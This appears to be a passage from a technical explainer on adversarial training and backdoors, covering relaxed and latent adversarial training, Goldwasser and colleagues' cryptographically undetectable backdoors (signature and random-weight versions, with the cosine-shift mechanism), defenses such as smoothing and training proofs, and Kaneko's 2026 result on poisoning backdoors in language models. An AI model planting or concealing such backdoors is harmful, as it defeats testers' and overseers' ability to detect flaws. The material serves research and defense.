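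Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger each wrote about in 2019, uses this difference. The adversary describes a kind of input instead of producing a specific input, and an evaluator judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on such inputs. Training then penalizes the model for the predicted failure. A related method, latent adversarial training, changes the values inside the network without looking for an input that would produce them.

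Both methods can give false alarms, since there may be no real input that fits the description or produces those internal values. Relaxed adversarial training also needs an evaluator who can predict the model's behavior, which is much harder from a neural network's weights than from readable code. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the two methods might speed up the search for attacks to train against, but they did not try either on KataGo.

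### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can defeat any practical search for failures. The trainer plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's label for any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.

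One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. To use the backdoor, the trainer signs the message and writes the signature into a small part of the input. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the model might still notice the added component.

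Another version hides the backdoor from testers who can see all the weights. It applies to a network with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights gᵢ comes from random draws:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

The trainer secretly draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution but otherwise trains the model honestly. With these gᵢ, adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each term in the sum and therefore changes the label.

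| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the tester may use | The model's answers | Answers, weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Survives further training | Yes, if built to do so | Unknown |

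Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This backdoor relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a random graph.

Any efficient search has practically no chance of finding such a backdoor, so finding nothing leaves the probability of such a flaw practically unchanged. Planting other flaws and confirming that the search finds them doesn't help, because a search can reliably find ordinary errors and still miss this one. An exact verifier with unlimited time would find the backdoor, but if the assumptions are correct, no verifier can do so efficiently in every case.

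The result doesn't show that accidental flaws are equally hard to find. KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups was accidental, and researchers found it without using the program's weights. The proof for testers who can see the weights covers only simple networks, and whether it extends to the deep networks in common use is still unknown.

Some protections do not depend on finding the backdoor. Smoothing removes backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows the amount of noise can design one that needs larger changes. A customer can also ask for proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The proof must cover the random draws, because the random-weight backdoor is planted by altering only those draws. Such proofs currently require much more computation than the training.

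Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers can't hide a backdoor's trigger rule in this way if they have less control and can influence the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it either. In tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

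Kaneko's result is about recovering the rule behind a backdoor, not discovering that a backdoor exists. To recover the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a tester who has found no failure doesn't have any.
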